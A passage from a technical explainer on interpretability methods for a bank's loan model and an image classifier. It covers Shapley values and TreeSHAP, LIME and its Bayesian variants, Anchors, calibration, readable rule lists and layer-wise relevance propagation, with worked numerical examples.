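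Using every subset takes on the order of 2ᴹ + M³ operations, plus the model runs. In practice the program samples subsets, so the answer varies a little from one run to the next. Lundberg and Lee found that the regression needed fewer model runs than direct sampling of orders to reach similar accuracy. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) combines a subset sampling scheme with ways to estimate the variance of the result, so that a user can tell whether a difference between two columns is larger than the sampling error.

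TreeSHAP avoids this sampling for tree ensembles. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, first describe a slow version, which walks down each tree once for every subset of features. It follows the applicant's branch at tests on known features and both branches at tests on missing ones, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that went that way. The fast version goes through each tree once and tracks what proportion of the subsets would reach each leaf, separately for each subset size because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on size.

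TreeSHAP reduces the time needed to compute Shapley values for a tree ensemble from the order of T·L·2ᴹ to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, M the number of features and D the greatest depth. It explained one prediction from an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth ten in 0.08 seconds, although the model's 100 features have about 10³⁰ subsets.

Because TreeSHAP walks down the tree, it can explain two trees differently even when they compute the same function. In the job and home example, suppose the model is a tree with one test, on the job. When the job is missing, the walk splits evenly between the branches whether or not the home is known, so TreeSHAP gives the job 0.5 and the home 0. Now suppose the tree tests the home first and then the job in each branch, with the same output as the first tree for every applicant. In the homeowner branch, 80%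 of training cases have a job, so v(home) is 0.8 and TreeSHAP gives the job 0.35 and the home 0.15.

Sundararajan and Najmi report that Lundberg, asked by email, described the implicit assumption as "the distribution generated by the tree". Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's results roughly tracked the marginal values on the drug data, so the method doesn't reliably compute the conditional expectation in its formula. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues kept the walk as the default and added an option that enforces feature independence. For the bank, that option shows more clearly what the model did.

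Tree ensembles make Shapley values practical for tables because they are accurate on such data and fast to explain. In the 2019 work, boosted trees (trees trained in sequence, each correcting the ones before) beat neural networks and linear models on three medical datasets. For one of them, a kidney disease dataset with 333 features, the team estimated that methods that work with any model would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute ordinary Shapley values with little sampling error, and more than three years to compute values that separate the interactions between features.

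### Estimating the conditional expectation

The conditional expectation in the job and home example came from four known probabilities. Real tables rarely allow this because exact matches are scarce. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every value in a row is unique, any single known feature identifies the applicant. The first feature in each order then gets the whole gap, so averaging over orders gives all features equal credit. Including similar applicants in the match helps, but the attributions then depend on how "similar" is defined.

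Olsen and Christensen divide the alternatives into two groups. Monte Carlo methods generate plausible values for the missing columns and average the model's outputs. They may draw the values from similar training cases, assume a standard family of distributions, or train a generative model. Regression methods predict the model's output directly from the known columns. This works because the conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. For the homeowners in the example, predicting 0.8 gives an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, while predicting the marginal 0.5 gives 0.25.

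The most accurate regression approach trains a separate model for each subset of columns, so neural networks had taken too long to train to be an option. Olsen and Christensen avoided this problem by using TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It takes a new table as context and predicts without further training, so the same network can handle every subset.

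On measurements of abalone (a shellfish) with eight features, TabPFN reduced the error by 3.3% compared with the best earlier method and took four minutes instead of about 12 hours. The earlier method ran on an ordinary processor and TabPFN on a graphics card, so the times are only roughly comparable. On a census dataset with 14 features, and therefore 16,384 subsets, TabPFN came close to the best tree-based estimator and took three days instead of 35. In those three days, it produced explanations for 162 people.

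TabPFN did worse when the model being explained was a random forest, whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. This weakness matters because tree ensembles are so common for tabular data. True Shapley values are unknown for real data, so the team measured how well each method predicted the model's output from partial information. Conditional expectations are by definition the best possible predictions for that task. A low error therefore shows that a method estimates conditional expectations well, but has no bearing on whether the bank should want them.

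*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) builds an estimator with copulas, functions that describe how variables depend on each other separately from how each varies alone. Its theory assumes continuous features, so it doesn't cover yes/no answers like those in the example.

Olsen and Christensen call conditional Shapley values standard in the field. Everyday use may differ, because *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* notes that the very popular shap package mainly gives marginal values, while the shapr package estimates conditional ones.

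### Reading the result and the objections to it

The explanation consists of a starting average and a list of signed contributions. For the applicant with a job and a home, the marginal version gives "average 0.5, job +0.5, home 0, output 1". The bank should check that the average and the contributions add up to the output. Without her job, the model's output would fall from 1 to 0, so the bank should not read +0.5 as the size of that drop. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the distance between the average and the output. To predict the effect of a change, the bank has to run the model again with the changed form.

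*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic setup doesn't fit what people want from an explanation, and advises against these explanations outside narrow settings where their meaning is clear. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) adds that researchers rarely check whether the axioms suit a given problem, and that testing them isn't easy. Any way of splitting credit has to follow some rules, and Shapley's are at least explicit, but this doesn't show that a method for dividing a payout fairly also gives a good explanation of why a loan was refused.

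Someone can mislead explanations that rely on off-distribution inputs by building a model that behaves differently on unrealistic cases than on real ones. Conditional expectations avoid such inputs if the estimates are good, but they can credit columns the model doesn't use. An easier precaution is to inspect some of the mixed rows behind a marginal explanation. In the job and home example, these rows do no harm because all four combinations of answers occur among real applicants.

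Huang and Marques-Silva object that features can receive non-zero values even when the prediction doesn't need them. Switching to the marginal expectation solves this problem for columns that the model ignores altogether. It doesn't help with a column that the model uses for some applicants but that makes no difference to the decision at hand. Suppose a model refuses only people who own a home and have no permanent job, and suppose half of all applicants answer yes to each question, independently. Our applicant has both. The job alone guarantees approval and the home alone doesn't, so no smallest set of answers that guarantees approval includes the home.

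The values are v(none) = 0.75, v(job) = 1, v(home) = 0.5 and v(both) = 1. The home gets ½ × [(0.5 − 0.75) + (1 − 1)] = −0.125, and the job gets ½ × [(1 − 0.75) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.375. Since the features are independent, the conditional expectation gives the same result. The home's value is negative because learning about the home before the job lowers the expected output. But an applicant could easily conclude that her home counted against her, when it made no difference to her approval. If she wants to know which answers were enough to secure the loan, a rule would be more useful than a list of contributions.

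Additive lists also hide interactions. Lundberg and colleagues (2018) use a toy model of disease risk that gives 80 to people with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else, with the four combinations equally common. The average is 20, and knowing only that a patient has one of the symptoms raises the expected risk to 40. For a patient with both, each symptom gets ½ × [(40 − 20) + (80 − 40)] = 30. A model in which each symptom independently added 30 points relative to the average would produce the same list, but the two models would predict very different risks for a patient with only a cough.

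Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, and the most common answer was an equal split. This supports the symmetry axiom, but participants had to give one number per symptom, so they could not answer that the points belonged to the combination.

SHAP interaction values make that answer possible. They take the part of the risk that appears only when both symptoms are present, 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, and split it into 10 for each symptom's entry with the other. Each symptom keeps a main effect of 30 − 10 = 20, so the two main effects and two interaction entries again add up to 60. For tree ensembles, the computation takes about M times as long as ordinary TreeSHAP. The 12-column loan application would have 12 main effects and 66 pairs, which is a lot for a loan officer to read, and an effect that needs three columns at once would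 still be divided among the pairs.

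## Rules, local models and Bayesian methods for tabular data

The bank needs other tools to determine which of an applicant's answers were enough to secure the loan and how reliable the model's probability is, because Shapley values show neither. Some of these tools explain the tree ensemble after training, and others replace it with a model that a loan officer can read in full.

### LIME fits a simple formula near one case

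Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A model with hundreds of trees has a complicated shape overall, but close to one applicant a linear formula may approximate it well. LIME looks for that formula in four steps:

1. Create a few thousand artificial applicants by randomly altering the real one.
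2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Give each a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real applicant and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight fades.
4. Pick a handful of features and find the linear formula g that minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², the weighted squared difference from the model's outputs.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. They describe how the score changes near the applicant, and they don't necessarily add up to the difference between her score and the average. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression but calculates the weights with the Shapley formula instead of a distance.

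LIME is quick on tables. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 artificial cases in under three seconds on a laptop. But the software draws each numerical column independently from a standard bell curve, so it can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a student with a surgeon's salary. If the model bends sharply even close to the applicant, no linear formula will be faithful to it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the artificial cases and showing the user the result.

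The kernel width is a harder problem. Suppose an applicant asks for a loan of 10,000, and the model's scores for loans of 7,000, 9,000, 11,000 and 13,000 are 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. With a width of 1,000, the two nearest loans dominate the fit, and the score appears to rise by about 0.10 for every extra 1,000. With a width of 10,000, all four loans count almost equally, and the score appears to fall by about 0.02, so the explanation changes sign even though the model and the applicant are the same. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) write in *BayLIME* that they know of no effective way to find the best width. They say people try several widths and check whether the explanation makes sense, which favours whatever those people already expected.

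LIME's explanation also changes from run to run, because each run draws new artificial cases. Zhao and colleagues tested it on an image network that labels a photograph "Bernese mountain dog". A time limit of 20 seconds allowed about 100 artificial cases per run, and three such runs highlighted noticeably different regions. Ribeiro and colleagues had called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", but they used 5,000 cases for their random forest, which probably explains part of the disagreement. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The bank's model takes little compute to run, so the bank can reduce this noise by drawing more cases, but it still has to choose a kernel width.

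### Putting intervals around the weights

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turned LIME and KernelSHAP into Bayesian methods, which they named BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. They write the model's output for an artificial case z as

f(z) = φᵀz + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

where φ holds the feature weights and ε is the error of the linear approximation. The error can be larger for cases far from the applicant, because their π(z) is small. The method starts from vague prior beliefs about φ and σ² and updates them with the model's outputs. The result is a probability distribution for each weight. Its centre is the weight that ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP would report from the same cases, and a 95% credible interval is a range that contains the weight with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

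One example uses records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. With 100 artificial cases, the intervals for feature importance overlapped too much to show which feature mattered most. With 2,000, one feature was clearly the most important. Likewise, a loan officer who sees overlapping intervals for income and loan size should not rank one above the other.

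Slack and colleagues then checked the intervals on random forests trained on the COMPAS records and on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications. They computed 95% intervals from 100 artificial cases and counted how often these contained the weight estimated from 10,000. BayesLIME's intervals contained it 95.5% of the time on COMPAS and 96.9% on German Credit, close to the target. BayesSHAP's contained it 87.9% and 89.6% of the time, so they missed about twice as often as they should have.

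The "true" weight in this test is the same method's answer with more samples, so the intervals cover sampling noise but not the error from a badly chosen kernel width. Slack and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear approximation may still fail on a highly non-linear model, and that models built to deceive LIME and SHAP would probably deceive the Bayesian versions too.

The intervals help the bank decide when to stop sampling. Their width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. The bank can use a short pilot run to estimate how many more cases it needs for a given width. For pictures of handwritten digits, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 cases depending on the picture and the certainty requested, so a single default number will often be too large or too small.

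BayLIME, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses Bayesian regression to bring in earlier knowledge. For a single numerical column, with the same weight w on every artificial case, the result is

μ = [λ / (λ + αwn)] × μ₀ + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] × β

Here β is the estimate from n new cases, α measures how precise those cases are, μ₀ is the earlier estimate, and λ is the number of cases that the earlier estimate counts for. If λ = 50 and αwn = 150, an earlier estimate of −0.10 and a new one of −0.20 combine to −0.175. The earlier estimate might come from explanations of similar applicants or from a different explanation method.

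Because μ₀ doesn't depend on the random draws or the kernel width, the combined answer changes less when either does. Zhao and colleagues report better consistency than LIME, and better fidelity to the model than LIME and SHAP. But consistency alone is a weak reason to choose a method, because with a very large λ, BayLIME returns the earlier estimate every time, whatever the model does. Slack and colleagues found that strong priors also made their own intervals unreliable. For the bank, a prior taken from similar applicants also pulls the explanation away from anything unusual about this applicant.

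### Anchors: a rule that is enough for the decision

A list of weights doesn't show which other cases it applies to. In *Why Should I Trust You?* and in most later uses, the reader has to guess how similar another case must be for the weights to hold. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a model that judges the tone of film reviews. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" contributes to a positive verdict, and a reader could wrongly expect it to do the same in "not good".

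Their alternative is an if-then rule called an anchor. Two numbers describe a rule A for a case x:

- Precision = E[1{f(z) = f(x)}], where z is a random case that satisfies A. This is the share of such cases that get the same prediction as x.
- Coverage = P(A holds for z), where z is any random case.

For tables, the program keeps the values that satisfy the rule and takes the rest of each row together from a real record. Precision is therefore a marginal expectation, and unrealistic combinations of kept and drawn values can affect it as they affect Shapley values.

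The model from the earlier example refuses only homeowners without a permanent job, and half of all applicants answer yes to each question, independently. It approves an applicant who has both a home and a permanent job. The rule "has a permanent job" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. The rule "owns a home" has a precision of only 0.5, because half of the homeowners have no permanent job. An anchor for her approval would mention the job but not the home, which received a puzzling Shapley value of −0.125.

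With 12 columns, there are too many possible rules to test, so the program uses a beam search. It starts with an empty rule, tries adding each available condition, keeps the ten most precise candidates and extends those in the next round. *MAnchors* (2025), which modifies the search to make it faster, notes that precision tends to rise and coverage to fall as the rule grows. The program returns the rule with the greatest coverage among those that meet the precision target.

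Most of the computation goes into sampling, because a rule's true precision is unknown and has to be estimated. The program treats the candidate rules like slot machines with unknown payouts. At each step it draws one more case for the rule with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops comparing them when the first rule's lower bound is within a set tolerance of the second's upper bound. It then keeps sampling the first rule until the lower bound on its precision rises above the target, and the rule is accepted, or the upper bound falls below the target, and the rule is rejected.

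Suppose the target is 0.95, and 114 of 120 sampled rows keep the predicted class. The estimated precision is 114/120 = 0.95, which looks like a pass. But a rule with a lower true precision could easily produce the same count. Hoeffding's inequality, which the earlier version of the method in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) used to compare candidates, gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of

0.95 − √(ln 20 / (2 × 120)) ≈ 0.95 − 0.11 = 0.84

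The 2018 version uses a bound based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The lower bound is the value p below 0.95 that solves

120 × [0.95 ln(0.95/p) + 0.05 ln(0.05/(1 − p))] = ln 20

which gives p ≈ 0.89. This bound is tighter because yes/no outcomes vary less when nearly all of them are yes, and Hoeffding's inequality ignores that. Neither bound reaches 0.95, so the program has to keep sampling.

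No number of rows will certify a rule whose observed share stays at exactly the 0.95 target. If the share settled at 0.98, the Kullback-Leibler bound would pass the target after about 250 rows and Hoeffding's after about 1,660. These figures apply to one rule checked once, and a search that compares many rules and checks the results repeatedly needs wider margins.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on a model of 400 boosted trees that predicts whether a loan on the Lending Club website will go bad. For one applicant, the anchor was a FICO score (a US credit rating) of 649 or less, which was enough for the model to predict "bad loan". For another with a middling score, the rule for "good loan" also required a loan amount between 5,400 and 10,000 dollars. On new loans, the anchors predicted the model's output correctly in 99.3% of the cases they covered. LIME explanations, applied to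 every new loan, were correct for 79.9%. An average anchor covered 28.4% of these loans, but only 4.8% of cases in data on released prisoners.

They also asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases, with "I don't know" as an option. On census records, after one explanation each, students with anchors were right every time they answered, but they answered for fewer than half of the cases. Students with LIME answered for 89.2% of the cases and were right 68.3% of the time. After a second explanation, accuracy on the census data was similar, at 87.4% for anchors and 89.9% for LIME, while on the prisoner data anchors led by 95.8% to 72.9%. The accuracy results are uneven, as one might expect from so few people, but the students consistently needed less time with anchors and were more willing to say that an explanation didn't apply.

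Anchors work badly near the point where the decision flips. Ribeiro and colleagues show a man for whom the model gives a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. His anchor uses nine of his 12 columns, so it describes almost nobody else. They suggest that LIME may be more informative here. The Alan Turing Institute adds that Anchors has to cut continuous columns into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. The 649 in the lending rule may be partly a product of those cuts, so the bank should not present it to an applicant as the model's exact pass mark.

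### Sufficient explanations under the data distribution

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, also look for a few features that are enough for the decision, but they average the model's prediction over the other features, conditional on the known ones. This expected prediction, written EP(z) for a set of known values z, is the same as the conditional value function in the Shapley calculation. For a case with a positive decision, the method finds the sets of at most k features with the highest EP, where the user chooses k. If several sets are tied, it picks the one whose values are most common in the data.

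In the earlier example of a model that approves anyone with a permanent job, 80% of homeowners have such a job, so EP(job) = 1 and EP(home) = 0.8. With k = 1, the explanation is the job. If applicants owned a home exactly when they had a permanent job, both values would be 1, and the method could return the home column even though the model doesn't use it. Conditional Shapley values can also credit that unused column.

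A more direct measure would be the same-decision probability, the chance that the decision stays the same once the missing values are known. Wang and colleagues avoid it for two reasons. It is very hard to compute, even for simple models, and it treats a score just above the approval threshold like a score of 0.99. They prove instead that a high expected prediction guarantees a minimum same-decision probability:

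same-decision probability > (EP − T) / (U − T)

T is the approval threshold and U is the highest score possible given the known features. If the average score is 0.9, the threshold 0.5 and the maximum 1, more than 80% of such applicants would still get approval.

This guarantee depends on the model of the data. Wang and colleagues learn that model as a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that allows exact calculation of such averages for decision trees and some other classifiers. In their experiments, they report more accurate guarantees than Anchors and shorter explanations than logical methods, which require that the decision never change. The bank would need to check the circuit against its own records before relying on the 80% figure.

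### Calibrating the probability before explaining it

An accurate explanation of a score can still mislead if the score is wrong. For example, if only 60% of applicants with a score of 0.8 repay, a loan officer who sees exactly how the columns add up to 0.8 still has the wrong risk. Calibration adjusts scores to match observed frequencies. Calibrated explanation methods explain the adjusted probability and show how uncertain it is, often using Venn-Abers predictors.

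The method, as described in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), needs a set of past cases held out from training. It adds the new applicant to this set twice, once as someone who repaid and once as someone who defaulted. Each time it fits an isotonic regression, a curve that turns scores into probabilities and never falls as the score rises. The two fits give the probabilities p₁ and p₀, which form an interval and can be combined into a single number, p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

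Every applicant at a given leaf of a decision tree has the same score. Suppose ten calibration cases reached the leaf and seven of them repaid. If the neighbouring leaves don't affect the fit, p₀ = 7/11 ≈ 0.64 and p₁ = 8/11 ≈ 0.73, and the single probability estimate is 0.67. With 700 repayments among 1,000 cases, the interval shrinks to 0.699–0.700. *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023) puts such intervals at the leaves of a readable tree, so anyone reading a rule can also see how certain its probability is.

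*Classifier Calibration at Scale* describes the interval as guaranteed to contain the true probability. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn--ABERS Predictors* (2022) limits the guarantee to calibration, which means, for example, that about 70% of the cases given a probability of 0.7 turn out positive. This guarantee applies to groups of cases, and the 2022 paper notes that nobody can build a predictor with a valid guarantee in the more general sense. The bank should therefore not tell an applicant that her own chance of repaying certainly lies between 0.64 and 0.73.

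A Venn-Abers interval is a range for the probability of repayment, while a BayesLIME interval is a range for a column's weight in an explanation, so either can be narrow while the other is wide.

### Models that people can read directly

The bank could instead use a model short enough to serve as its own explanation. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) developed Bayesian rule lists for this purpose in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*. Each list has "if", "else if" and "else" lines, each with a probability, and the first line that fits a case determines its prediction.

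The algorithm first collects every condition, or pair of conditions, that is common enough in the data. It then proposes lists by moving, adding or removing a line at random, and favours those that fit the data well. A prior distribution favours short lists with few conditions per line. Each line's probability comes from counting. With the team's uniform prior on each line's risk, if 24 of the 100 patients a line covers had a stroke, the estimated risk is (24 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 24.5%. The credible interval narrows as the number of patients grows.

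They tested the method on insurance records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Within a year, 14% had a stroke. The algorithm used age, sex and more than 4,000 recorded drugs and conditions to produce lists of seven lines. Each line applies only to patients who fit none of the lines above it. One list begins with patients over 60 who have paralysis on one side of the body, and gives them a stroke risk of 58.9% (interval 53.8% to 63.8%). The next two lines give a risk of 47.8% for patients with a cerebrovascular disorder and 23.8% for those who have had a mini-stroke. Near the end, the remaining patients aged 70 or under have a risk of 4.6%.

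Letham and colleagues compared models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke above one who didn't. CHADS₂ and CHA₂DS₂-VASc are scores that doctors calculate by hand.

| Model | AUC | Readable, according to Letham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many rule lists | 0.775 | No |
| Random forest | 0.774 | No |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on its weights | 0.767 | No |
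| Single rule list | 0.756 | Yes |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | No |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | Yes |
| Single decision trees (two algorithms) | 0.704 | Yes |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | 0.677 | Yes |

The single list clearly beat the medical scores. It scored 0.018 lower than the random forest, which means the forest ranked about 18 more pairs correctly in every 1,000. Averaging over many lists closed the gap but made the model unreadable. Lists from different parts of the data overlapped but were not identical, so a condition missing from one list may still be relevant to strokes.

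A Bayesian network, another readable option, is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones that point to it. Suppose arrows run from "job" and "home" to "repays", and the table gives a repayment probability of 0.95 for homeowners with a job and 0.80 for homeowners without one. If a homeowner leaves the job question blank and 80% of homeowners have a job, the network gives a repayment probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92. The missing answer doesn't need to be filled in because the network already models how the answers are related. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) thought that machine learning practitioners might be able to interpret a small network, while lay people might prefer a few weighted features. Readers may also assume the arrows show causes, even though the same data can often support an arrow in either direction.

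Additive models have the form

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(age) + … + f₁₂(years in job)

where each function can be a curve that the bank prints as a graph. A loan officer reads one number from each graph and adds them up. Marginal Shapley values for this model are just those numbers measured from their averages, so a separate SHAP calculation brings no new information. The drawback is that a plain additive model can't express an interaction such as the one between fever and cough, unless someone adds a term for that pair.

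The simplest additive models are scoring systems with whole-number points. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives an example, produced by a learning algorithm, that predicts rearrest within three years. It has five items, each of which adds or subtracts one point. A total of 1 corresponds to a risk of 50.0% and a total of 2 to 73.1%.

### Rudin's case for readable models and the cost in accuracy

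Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for important decisions and stop explaining opaque ones. Her central claim is that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on tables with meaningful columns and well-prepared data. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because her team could read the results, they found errors in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm had.

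Rudin also argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%. This objection applies directly to LIME, which substitutes a simpler formula for the model. It applies less well to marginal Shapley values, which are exact averages of the model's own outputs when the bank computes them in full. Those averages still leave out most of how the model works, and Rudin would prefer to call them summaries of predictions.

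Her best-known example is CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found three rules based on age, sex and prior offences that predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The simple list is also less prone to data-entry errors because it needs fewer entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

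The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence against tree ensembles than it first appears. Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that it might be readable if its owner published it. Matching COMPAS therefore shows that a secret score was unnecessary, but it isn't the same as matching the best model a learning algorithm can produce from the same records.

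A common objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) write that rule-based models are not accurate enough in many domains, and that almost none suit text or images. On tabular data, the readable model in the stroke study had an AUC 0.018 lower than a random forest's. That comparison is from 2015 and leaves out boosted trees, which did better than linear models in the 2019 tests by Lundberg and colleagues. A result from stroke patients also can't be assumed to hold for loans. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that use an opaque model to report how accurate a readable one would be. For the bank, this means training a rule list and an additive model on the same records as the tree ensemble and comparing all three on applicants left out of training. It could then report the difference in loans and money, which its managers can weigh more easily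 than a difference in AUC.

### Choosing between a ranking, a rule, an interval and a readable model

If the readable model does about as well as the ensemble, the bank has little reason to keep the ensemble and explain it afterwards. If the readable model does too poorly to replace the ensemble, the choice of explanation depends on who asks for it and how they will use it.

| Output | When to choose it | What to check before using it |
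|---|---|---|
| Ranking (Shapley values, LIME) | The reader wants to know which columns moved the score most | Whether the order survives a second run and, for LIME, a different kernel width |
| Rule (Anchors, sufficient explanations) | The reader wants to know what was enough for the decision, or will predict similar cases | The lower bound on precision, and how many applicants the rule covers |
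| Interval (BayesLIME, BayesSHAP, Venn-Abers) | A small difference could change what the reader does | Whether the interval concerns the explanation or the prediction |
| Readable model | Auditors or staff must check the whole logic | The loss of accuracy on the bank's own data |

An applicant just below the approval threshold is hard to explain with a rule, because her anchor may need nearly every column on the form. A ranking with intervals and the calibrated probability will usually be more useful to her. If she wants to know what to change before applying again, she needs a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change that would reverse the decision.

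## Explaining an image classifier with layer-wise relevance propagation

The bank's tools for tables are hard to use on the photograph because most of them replace some inputs and run the model again. Binder (2022), in *XAI beyond looking at heatmaps*, calls Shapley values the theoretically optimal way to divide up a prediction if the model can run on any subset of its features. He considers this a very strong assumption for data other than tables. Binder helped invent LRP, which uses only the numbers the network computes while it classifies the whole picture.

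### From the class score to the heatmap

Suppose a convolutional network labels the photograph "dog". Explaining that label takes six steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and store the output of every neuron (its activation).
2. Choose the class to explain. The relevance of its output neuron is the class score, and the other output neurons get zero.
3. Merge any batch normalisation layers into neighbouring layers.
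4. Assign a propagation rule to each layer.
5. Starting at the output, divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, layer by layer, down to the pixels.
6. Add up the relevance of each pixel's three colours and draw the totals as a heatmap.

The score in step 2 usually comes from just before softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "dog" can rise because the score for "cat" falls, so an explanation of the probability would mix evidence for dogs with evidence against cats. If the network wrongly chooses "cat", the user can start from the "dog" score to find the evidence for the right answer, as Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

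Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to make training more stable. After training it is a fixed linear operation, so merging it with a neighbouring layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If a layer computes 2a + 1 and the normalisation subtracts 3 and divides by 4, a single layer that computes 0.5a − 0.5 can replace both.

Pooling layers shrink the picture by combining neighbouring values. If the layer keeps the largest value, the neuron that supplied it gets all the relevance. If the layer averages the values, the ordinary rules apply. Convolutional networks usually use ReLU, the function max(0, x), as their non-linear step, and relevance passes through it unchanged. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), LRP's inventors proposed the rules only for networks with ReLU.

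The way a heatmap is drawn also affects what a reader sees. When Samek and colleagues overlaid heatmaps on pictures, they took the absolute value of each pixel's relevance and blurred the result. Taking absolute values hides the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. If the software also scales each heatmap to its own maximum, a weak explanation looks as vivid as a strong one.

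### Conservation and the propagation rules

Write aⱼ for the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ for the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and R for relevance. LRP aims to keep the total the same at every layer:

f(x) = … = Σₖ Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ

Here k runs over one layer, j over the layer below it, and i over the inputs. In practice the equality is only approximate, because each neuron also adds a constant, its bias, and the relevance assigned to biases never reaches the pixels.

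The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each lower neuron contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σₘ aₘwₘₖ ] × Rₖ

The sum over m covers every neuron that feeds k, plus the bias. The basic rule works badly when large contributions cancel. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of +100 and −99. They add up to 1, so the rule sends a relevance of +100 to one lower neuron and −99 to the other. Small differences between two large numbers can then dominate the heatmap.

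The epsilon rule adds a small positive number to the denominator:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / (ε + Σₘ aₘwₘₖ) ] × Rₖ

An active neuron whose contributions add up to z passes on a fraction z/(z + ε) of its relevance and absorbs the rest. With ε = 1, a neuron with z = 3 passes on 75%, and one with z = 0.1 passes on 9%. Neurons with weak or contradictory input therefore fade from the explanation. In the example of cancelling contributions, the shares fall from +100 and −99 to +50 and −49.5. The effect depends strongly on the size of ε. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), the comparison on computer-generated scenes, used ε = 0.001, which would leave the original shares almost unchanged.

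The gamma rule, which Montavon, Binder and colleagues introduced in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, gives extra weight to positive connections:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σₘ aₘ(wₘₖ + γwₘₖ⁺) ] × Rₖ

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, the shares in the example are +1.98 and −0.98.

The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

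Rⱼ = Σₖ [ α(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σₘ(aₘwₘₖ)⁺ − β(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σₘ(aₘwₘₖ)⁻ ] × Rₖ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count, so the positive and negative shares of relevance are +1 and 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, they are +2 and −1. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) favours the second setting based on appearance, because it gives "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". The R package described in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) uses a different convention, requiring α + β = 1, so its β has the opposite sign.

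The lowest layer needs its own rule. Gamma and alpha-beta assume inputs of zero or more, but pixel values can be negative after the usual rescaling. The pixel-layer rule, known as zᴮ, uses the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value hᵢ that each pixel can take:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₘ(xₘwₘⱼ − lₘwₘⱼ⁺ − hₘwₘⱼ⁻) ] × Rⱼ

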